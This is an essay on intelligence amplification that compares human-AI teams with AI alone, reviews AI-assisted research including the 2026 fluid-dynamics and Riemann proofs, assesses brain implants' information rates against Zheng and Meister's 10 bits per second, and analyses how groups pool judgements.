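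The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss on decision tasks and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image. In a typical decision experiment, the AI recommends an answer and the person accepts or rejects it, as in the override example. In creative work, each partner can contribute a different part. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks, so the evidence for a gain on them was much weaker than the evidence for a loss on decisions.

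These results are dated. Most of the systems studied were far weaker than current AI, and the search ended only seven months after the release of ChatGPT. If the pattern has held, better AI should have made joint gains on decisions rarer, because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks.

A later trial in *Nature Medicine* fits that expectation. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Users often left out details the model needed, or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The gap came largely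 from the conversation, since the models received the full scenario when tested alone but only what users typed when working with them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts.

Workplace trials often leave out the AI-only condition. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This is a gain for the individuals, and it suggests that AI can replace some of what a colleague provides. It doesn't show that people with AI do better than AI alone, because nobody scored ideas that the AI had produced unaided.

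People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on about half of them, chosen at random. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks users how much time AI saves them.

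### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Someone who did 45 hours of work in 38 would be working about 18 per cent faster, which is useful but far less than the 6.7-fold gain that Licklider's record would allow.

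The survey also gives a reason for the difference. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25 per cent who said it had shrunk. AI makes it easier to come up with hypotheses, but someone still has to test them, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps much less with lab experiments. Licklider's arithmetic applies here to physical work as well as to thought, since the slow stage limits the speed of the whole process whether a person or a machine does the fast stages.

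Scientists now also hand over to AI some of the work that Licklider reserved for people. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of requests, they followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. It is impossible to tell from the messages how much the scientists checked elsewhere, or whether the follow-ups improved anything. Both studies come largely from companies that sell AI, although the finding of a growing backlog is unlikely to help them sell it.

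A case from cancer research passes the removal test more clearly. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells it from a feature in *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Google's Co-Scientist system how to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The remaining strategy reversed the laboratory's usual thinking. Others had tried to dissolve the protein clusters that switch the gene on, but the system proposed gluing them together until the DNA became unreadable.

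Before the system started reading, Pertl and a colleague had spent almost an hour correcting it. It had confused the clusters, which were the target, with the drug, and had treated them as always activating genes, though some do the opposite. Without these corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that doesn't exist. The colleague said the laboratory would not have had the idea without the AI, since its members had never thought of anything like it. But the idea was a hypothesis, not a treatment, and when Pertl later repeated the request, limiting it to the time and budget of a doctorate, the system found nothing viable.

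AI tools that help individual scientists might also harm science as a whole. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others. The range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. Still, if everyone consults similar systems, many people may get the same suggestion, and individual gains need not make the group more capable.

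### Two proofs about fluids

In 2026 AI helped to settle one of the great problems of mathematics twice, with very different human involvement. The problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up" under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A flow blows up if its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on it. The agents took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. A computer then checked a formal version of the proof.

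OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work but did not supply the mathematical argument. They chose the problems and gave different versions of each to different groups of agents. They added some easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. When about 100 agents solved the Euler problem, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

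The work would have suffered without these people, though nobody ran an experiment to measure how much. Moving effort to the most promising problem and sharing partial results are sensible ways to manage research, but they don't require deep knowledge of fluids, and an AI could probably do both.

The agents also depended on earlier human work. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes the mathematician Benjamin Antieau, who said the agents were following a programme others had developed over many years. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had found a way to build a blowup in stages by adding ever finer corrections to a flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already extending that method with AI. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that it later traced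 to the pair. It denies having seen their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result, blowup with no outside force. This also answers the version that allows a force, because the force can be set to zero. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a proof made with heavy use of AI along a route that experts already considered promising. The proof starts from an approximate numerical solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then shows rigorously that a true solution lies close by.

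The stronger theorem should not be credited to the greater human role, because the two efforts used different models, more than two months apart. By OpenAI's account, its agents had also solved the unforced version of the Euler problem in September, in about 50 hours, so agents working with little mathematical guidance could solve a problem without a force.

The human contribution is easier to see after the proof exists. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks rewriting their earlier results on related equations, after a first version they called the worst write-up in the history of mathematics. Tao (2026) recalls in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him by telephone in half an hour. For Tao, solving a famous problem is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. The team might prove nearly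 as many theorems without its mathematicians, but they matter a great deal to what mathematicians understand, at least until AI explains its proofs as well as Buckmaster did.

The division of labour was clearer in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers thin out and was released the same day. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler setting he already understood. Anthropic's model Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the pair "a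 very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

There would almost certainly have been no proof without Claude, but no one knows whether there would have been one without Alpöge. His choice of direction may have been essential, or it may have saved Claude some weeks of searching. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the problem alone, with the same computing power and preferably many times, and compare the results with runs that an expert had steered.

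### Goals and judgement

Defenders of the partnership can reply that these comparisons overlook the human's role, which is to supply the goal. An AI that proves theorems nobody wants is useless, so the person contributes something even if they do none of the work. David Brin's proposal, as Vinge retells it, reserves this role for the organic part of the brain.

The reply is right about usefulness, and in Ashby's terms it even describes an enormous amplification. Choosing one of the six Millennium Prize problems that were still open in August takes log₂6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and OpenAI's agents turned a choice of that size into a proof. But the Clay Mathematics Institute published the list in 2000, and almost anyone could have picked a problem from it. A contribution that any person could make doesn't raise the team's intelligence above the AI's.

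Vinge's claim that amplification could succeed even if AI research failed can hold only if people add some ability that the machine lacks. If they supply only goals, the machine has to be able to do everything else. Building such a machine would itself be success in AI research, so amplification would not be a separate route.

Judgement could be such an ability, and unlike the choice of goals, it can be tested by counting repairs and spoiled answers. Pertl's hour of corrections took this kind of judgement. It is also needed after a computer has checked a formal proof. The checker confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody has to make sure that this is the statement mathematicians care about, because if it isn't, millions of correct lines are worthless.

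These contributions take little time and have a large effect, but they may not last. The corrections to Co-Scientist came from people who knew enough cancer biology to notice the misreading. As Infobae points out, students acquire such knowledge by doing the tasks that AI is taking over. AI is also getting better at interpreting the question. Human judgement could stop helping because AI improves, because people lose practice, or both. It will probably matter for longer in fields such as biology, where results can't be checked quickly, than it did in chess.

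A faster link to the machine would have helped Alpöge with the Riemann proof only if it also increased how much he could understand at once. The proof's code runs to 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Someone reading one line a second without sleep would need about 197 days to finish. A screen can display the lines much faster than that, and so could a device that bypassed the eyes, but Alpöge's difficulty was understanding the argument.

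## Brain implants and the limits of bandwidth

Many people who want to connect brains directly to computers think the body slows them down. Their argument runs:

1. People think much faster than they can speak or type.
2. The body is therefore the bottleneck between a person and a machine.
3. An implant can bypass the body and remove the bottleneck.
4. Without the bottleneck, the person becomes far more capable.

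The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink and presents implants as a way for people to keep up with AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he asked listeners to imagine communicating clearly 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than normal. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* quotes an October 2026 post in which he wrote that within a few years the output of Neuralink's device would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing.

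People converse at about 160 words a minute. At a thousand times that rate, a speaker could transmit an 80,000-word novel in 30 seconds. But unless the novel already existed, the speaker would also have to compose it in 30 seconds, so the benefit of a faster connection depends heavily on how quickly people can compose what they want to send.

### How fast people think

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, compared human performance in many tasks, from typing to video games, and found that people typically work at about 10 bits per second.

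*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) defines a task and the set of things a person might do in it, then measures how much uncertainty about the outcome the person removes each second. Only differences that change the outcome count. When typing, pressing a different key carries information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not.

A skilled typist conveys about 10 bits of information per second. Typing about 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because a reader can often guess the next letter from the text so far. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂27 ≈ 4.8 bits, and the typist would convey 48 bits per second.

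Typing alone can't show whether the fingers or the brain limits the speed. Solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded is a better test, because the solver studies the cube first, then puts on the blindfold and works from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for roughly 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second. The solver's hands do almost nothing during those seconds, yet the rate is close to the typist's, which suggests that the brain is the limit and weakens step 2.

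According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in nearly a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the information rate of behaviour. They describe an "outer brain" that handles this fast input and an "inner brain" that makes the slow choices.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They argue that movement engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. If they are right, an implant might draw far more than 10 bits per second from the brain to control a robotic arm. This would help someone who has lost the use of their arms, but signals for unconscious movement, such as those that maintain balance, do not help a person express an idea.

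The figure also depends on how well the person estimating it can predict the next action. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives about 35 bits per second for speech, while the one-bit-per-character rule gives about 13 for ordinary conversation. This threefold difference matters for the science but has little effect on a forecast of hundredfold or thousandfold gains.

A more serious objection is that all these tasks measure what people do, and thought might be faster. Rodney Korba tried to measure its speed in *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990). He had people solve short verbal problems in their heads and then write out what they had been thinking in full sentences. Judging by the length of those sentences, they had been thinking at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute. That figure may overstate how many words passed through their minds, because they may have thought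 in a kind of shorthand and composed some of the sentences only when asked.

Jiang grants that nobody knows how large a hidden stream of plans and meanings might be, so step 1 could still be true, though the evidence for it is weak. To use such a stream, an implant would have to read the shorthand, and someone or something would then have to expand it into words other people could follow.

### What implants have achieved

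Neuralink's N1 implant sits in the skull and records from about 1,000 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the brain. As a paralysed participant tries to move a hand, software learns which patterns of neural firing go with which intended movement. Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by 25 November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a study that companies use to seek permission to sell a device, but has not approved the implant itself.

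On 1 October Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor. Researchers usually score such control with a grid of squares, on which the user must click whichever square lights up. If the grid has N squares and the user makes C correct and W wrong selections in t seconds, the rate is

log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t.

On a grid of 900 squares, each selection counts as about 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 bits per second requires about 69 more correct selections than wrong ones per minute.

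The previous company record was 10.39 bits per second, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), which also warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. Neuralink says the new record beats most able-bodied people. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures, which put the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. This compares one trial participant's best score with an average, and it would be fairer to give the mouse users the same amount of practice. Even taken at face value, the record is at most about 40 per cent above the average for mouse users.

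The same project also reduced the time some users spend recalibrating the software, which probably matters more to the participants. Signals from neurons drift, so users had to recalibrate for about ten minutes a day. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable as the signals change, and some users now need only ten minutes a week.

Speech implants work in a similar way, except that the participant tries to talk. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of one in daily life and is the fullest such record. The participant is a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech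 sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns the estimates into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as correct at once, corrected another 13 per cent, and called 26 per cent mostly correct. His carers still spend about 20 minutes a day connecting and starting the system.

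Neuralink's early speech result is faster. ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. The company announced this on 28 October without a full paper, and did not say what speaking task it used or how long the performance lasted. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* and 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) describe two university teams that had reached similar speeds in 2023 with many more errors.

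| Speech implant | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | 1,024 | about 25% |
| Stanford University (2023) | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| University of California, Davis (2026), trying to speak aloud | 31 | 125,000 | under 1% |
| University of California, Davis (2026), mouthing silently | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink (2026), company announcement | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% |

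Each row describes one person, and the participants had different illnesses and tried to speak in different ways. The Davis rows come from tests in which the man repeated sentences from a screen. Progress since 2023 has been mostly in accuracy and reliability. Speeds have stayed at about half the speed of conversation, so a healthy person dictating to a phone still communicates faster than these participants.

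Words leave out part of what people express by voice. The Davis group is also working on turning brain signals directly into sound, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Johnson reports in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that listeners could make out 94 per cent of the words after a reanalysis, and that a trained singer with ALS managed a musical scale.

### Devices that leave the brain tissue alone

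An implant has little appeal for a healthy person if a cap or a headset can do the same job. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 uses magnetoencephalography, which measures neurons' faint magnetic fields from outside the skull. Meta trained it on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, each of whom typed for ten hours inside the scanner. It gets 39 per cent of words wrong on average and 22 per cent for the best volunteer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. A keyboard would have recorded the same typing without these errors. When the signal is unclear, its language model tends to produce a fluent sentence that the volunteer never typed.

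Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026. It hopes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to use ultrasound to carry signals in and out. Getting the molecules into neurons would probably take some form of gene therapy, which has its own risks.

Existing ultrasound systems mostly track blood flow, which changes a second or more after the neurons fire. In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (2023), Whitney Griggs, Sumner Norman and colleagues removed a piece of a monkey's skull to let the ultrasound through, and could then tell which of eight directions the monkey meant to move in. A choice among eight is 3 bits, so at one choice every few seconds, the monkey conveyed about one bit per second or less. Ultrasound can cover a wide area in fine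 detail, but a method that relies on blood flow will remain slow, so Merge Labs needs its molecules to track neural activity more directly.

### The bandwidth funnel

Jiang uses the term "BCI I/O myth" for the assumption that human communication will speed up in proportion to the capacity of the interface. He replaces it with a "bandwidth funnel" of three levels, each narrower than the one before. The first is interface capacity. The second is decodable information, which is what software can reliably tell apart in the neural signals. The third is confirmed input and output, which is what the person can use, or recognise and endorse as their own expression.

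Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 channels, which can supply some 200 million bits per second, but its best user conveys only 11 bits per second.

Results from the company Paradromics belong at the middle level. Its engineers played tones to two sheep and worked out from the animals' brain signals which tone each had heard. In a poster, Paradromics (2026) reported average rates of about 202 and 230 bits per second. On its website, the company says these rates are 10 to 20 times higher than those in clinical trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, the university programme that includes the Davis participant. The test shows that the implant picks up the brain's response to sound in great detail, which should help a decoder. But the sheep were not choosing or expressing anything, so the test gives little evidence of how fast a person could communicate.

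Recording from more neurons reduces errors at first, even if the final message is small, because the signal for a simple intention may be scattered among thousands of noisy neurons. The gains then shrink. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost contact with most of his electrodes when the threads pulled back from his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent were working. Even so, Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second in 2024. Two years later, after better surgery and much better software, the record is about 40 per cent higher.

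Neuralink plans to go from 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. Jiang would expect this to make decoding more reliable but to increase the rate of expression by much less than threefold. His paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how performance changes with the number of electrodes, so the increase will be a useful test of his view.

The last level is narrow partly because people don't want to express everything they think. A good enough implant could detect a word the user has considered and rejected, or an irritation they would rather keep private. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes an implant that decodes words people only imagine saying. In slides for the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025) reports 146 words a minute, with 29 per cent of words wrong in a vocabulary of 50. If all 50 words were equally likely and all were decoded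 correctly, this would be 146/60 × log₂50 ≈ 14 bits per second. Bypassing the muscles brought the speed almost up to that of conversation, but the information rate stayed close to Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second.

The same researchers added a password that the user has to imagine before the system decodes anything. This takes little time if one password covers a whole conversation, but approving every phrase would take much longer.

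Predictive software could widen the last level in one sense. If it drafts a complete letter and the user approves it with a single thought, one bit of input produces thousands of bits of text. During a three-day visit to a speech participant, Neuralink's engineers built a way for him to give tasks to Grok, Musk's AI system. But Grok supplies most of the content, and a person who approves drafts faster than they can read them is not really checking them.

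### Restoring an ability and raising one

Nearly all the results so far restore something the participant had lost. Communicating at 56 words a minute is a great gain for a man who can't speak or move, but it would slow down someone who can speak normally. Cursor control has reached a record above the able-bodied average, but better control of a computer doesn't help the user work out what to do with it.

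Memory prostheses come closer to improving a mental ability. They stimulate the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, or regions that work with it. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011), Theodore Berger and colleagues trained rats to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. They recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus and built a model that predicted firing in the second part from firing in the first. When a drug disrupted the rats' memory, stimulation with the predicted pattern partly restored it. Undrugged rats given the same stimulation remembered better than normal. However, the rats only had to remember one bit, left or right, which is far less than a person remembers from a conversation.

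Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis in people in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). The volunteers had epilepsy, and doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. They saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation that imitated each person's pattern of brain activity during successful memory raised short-term memory performance by about 37 per cent over their unstimulated results.

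In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues used a simpler method with 25 patients learning lists of words. A computer stimulated the brain only when it detected activity that usually preceded forgetting. Recall improved by about 15 per cent, so someone who would have remembered 40 words out of 100 would remember 46.

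Timing and location seem to matter a lot. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulation without this kind of targeting made recall worse.

The human trials don't clearly show whether stimulation enhanced memory or repaired it. Epilepsy often damages memory, and none of the volunteers was healthy, since no doctor would put electrodes in a healthy brain for such a study. The rat experiment is better evidence that stimulation can raise memory above its normal level. A notebook works better than stimulation for remembering word lists, but a person can think with what they remember in a way they can't with an unopened notebook.

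### Bostrom's case against implants

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that implants would lead to superintelligence. One is that surgery is dangerous, and a person with a severe disability has far more to gain from it than a healthy one. He cited evidence that Parkinson's patients with electrodes deep in their brains did worse than comparable patients at verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Neuralink reports no serious adverse events from its device, but its 30 recipients are too few to reveal uncommon harms, and few have had the implant for long. Surgical risk is a reason to expect slow adoption, but it isn't a fundamental limit, since surgery may become much safer.

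Most of the benefits a healthy person might want are also available without surgery. Bostrom pointed out that people don't need a cable in the brain to use the internet. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a large visual system that evolved to interpret them. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 21 bits of text per second, at one bit per character. The retina could deliver nearly half a million times as much, so its bandwidth does not limit reading speed.

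Bostrom argued that extra data would do little to improve thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved too. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so a full upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for an artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had one could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

Musk's supporters can fairly reply that the retina only brings information in, while people are much slower at getting it out. People read faster than they speak, and speak faster than they type. But dictation already gives healthy people the speed of speech, and the implant results give no reason to expect that an implant would be much faster. As with Licklider's preparation time, the benefit also depends on how much of the day output takes. If typing fills a tenth of someone's working day, making it instantaneous would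 speed up their work by only about 11 per cent.

Another reply is that nobody would need to work out the brain's codes, because the brain could learn to use a new connection by itself. Cochlear implants are good evidence for this. They stimulate the hearing nerve through only about 12 to 22 electrodes, and many users who at first hear something like noise come to understand speech well. Bostrom thought that if the brain is so adaptable, one might as well present the new data to the eyes or ears and avoid surgery. His answer works for data that a screen can show, but not for memory stimulation, which changes how well the brain stores what it has already seen.

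The most promising reply is to upgrade only one part of the brain, granting that upgrading everything would mean building an AI. An exocortex is a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works with it the way the brain's own parts work together. A partial exocortex might only let people hold more items in mind at once. Most people can keep only about four items in working memory, which may limit how complicated an argument they can follow. If the rest of the brain could use forty, a device much simpler than a general intelligence might produce a large gain.

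Damage to one small part of the brain can limit what the rest can do. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, although his intelligence test scores stayed normal. But enlarging a healthy part might not help as much as removing it hurts. For example, the rest of the brain developed alongside a working memory of ordinary size and might be unable to use one ten times larger.

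The possibility of partial exocortices weakens Bostrom's argument. A useful upgrade need not be a prosthesis for the whole brain, and nobody has shown that a person with a much better memory would be only slightly more capable. His conclusion is harder to dispute for superintelligence, which has to cover nearly all fields, because the more fields an exocortex has to improve, the more of the thinking it has to do itself.

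### Vinge's estimates and the growing brain

Vernor Vinge anticipated much of the difficulty in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that crude links into the brain might be feasible at low bit rates, because people learn so flexibly that engineers might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. No clinical device is near that rate yet, at least by the measures Neuralink and Zheng and Meister use, but much lower rates have proved useful. The man in the Davis trial holds a full-time job using a device that conveys text at about 5 bits per second.

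Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second. To build one, engineers would have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. The link would also take over a path the brain already uses for seeing. Vinge called adding a fast link alongside the existing paths "vastly more intractable" and said that simply putting a grid of receivers into a brain would not achieve this.

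He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming. He proposed experiments on animal embryos that would give the developing brain access to complex simulated neural structures. He expected no success at amplifying intelligence in the early years, but thought the work might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

Later research supports part of the idea. Children born deaf usually learn to understand speech much better if they receive a cochlear implant in their first years than if they receive one as adults. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual area do. When only this rewired area could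 detect a light, the ferrets responded to it as something they saw.

A young brain can evidently learn to interpret input that its cells would not normally receive. But the brain area that came to process vision in the ferrets had lost its normal input from the ears, so the animals did not gain an extra sense. An embryo with an additional input would also need brain tissue to process it, which might weaken some other ability. Vinge's simulated structures might avoid that loss by doing the processing themselves, but only if engineers could build artificial circuits that a growing brain would use as its own.

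## When groups of people outperform their members

People can link their minds without surgery, by talking, writing and voting. To see whether this makes them smarter, researchers have compared groups with both their average member and their best one. Beating the average member is easy, because a group can do it by letting its best member decide. Comparing a group's joint answer with a vote on its members' separate answers, or an average of them, is also useful because it shows whether discussion adds anything.

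### Votes and averages

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result about majority voting in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and members make mistakes independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (considering only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

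For example, if each member is right 60 per cent of the time, all three members of a small group are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. With eleven members the figure rises to 75 per cent, and with 101 members to about 98 per cent. If each member were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

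This is a pooling gain, which comes only from combining several noisy judgements so that some of their errors cancel. The members don't have to learn anything from each other or even meet.

Averaging numerical estimates works similarly. If people's errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error of the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging a hundred people's guesses of a weight would cut the typical error to a tenth of one person's.

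### Errors that members share

Real groups rarely get the full gain, because their members tend to make the same mistakes. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, jurors hear the same witnesses, think with the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. A witness who lies convincingly will mislead most of them.

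Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the other 20 per cent. Each juror is right 65 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 40 per cent of the time when it is misleading, which is 60 per cent overall. A large jury will nearly always be right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. A jury of 101 is therefore right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding a million more jurors would not help.

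Averages have a similar limit. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of n errors has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

As n grows, this falls towards ρσ² but never below it. With ρ = 0.2, ten people are only as good as 3.6 independent ones, and a million are no better than five. Recruiting people who make different mistakes soon becomes more valuable than recruiting more people.

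Discussion can make a group's average more or less accurate. It lets members correct each other, which lowers σ, but it also spreads persuasive mistakes, which raises ρ. Connecting people more closely would have the same two effects, so it would not automatically make their average more accurate.

### Pairs who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, measured what two people gain by talking. Both members of a pair saw two very brief displays of striped patches. One display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their accuracy rose with contrast.

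They found that a pair's sensitivity was close to

(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

This is what we would expect if the partners told each other how confident they were and took both reports at face value. Suppose each person perceives the true contrast difference, D, plus some noise. Their confidence is the difference they perceive divided by the standard deviation of their noise, so it averages sD and has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the two reports then averages (s₁ + s₂)D. Because the partners' noise is independent, the variances add to 2, giving the sum a standard deviation of √2. Dividing s₁ + s₂ by √2 gives the formula.

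Two equally good observers therefore do about 41 per cent better together than alone. If r is the weaker partner's sensitivity as a fraction of the stronger one's, the pair's sensitivity is (1 + r)/√2 times the stronger partner's. The pair outperforms its better member only if r is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that, the stronger partner would do better alone, because the weaker one adds little signal but just as much noise as the stronger one.

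Bahrami and colleagues confirmed this by secretly adding noise to one partner's display. In most pairs where one member was less than 40 per cent as sensitive as the other, the joint answers were worse than the better member's. In other experiments, pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned after each trial who had been right. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still outperformed their better member.

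The researchers also considered the case where partners could share both what they saw and how reliable their perception was. The pair's best possible sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger partner = 1) | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing signals and their reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
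| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

The last column is a rough guide to how little a direct link between brains could add on a task like this. Equal partners already get the full benefit by talking, and very unequal partners can defer to the better one. Sharing the signals themselves improves sensitivity by at most about 8 per cent over the better of those two options, when r is about 0.41. The pair might achieve this without a link if they knew how reliable each of them was and discounted the weaker one's confidence by the right amount.

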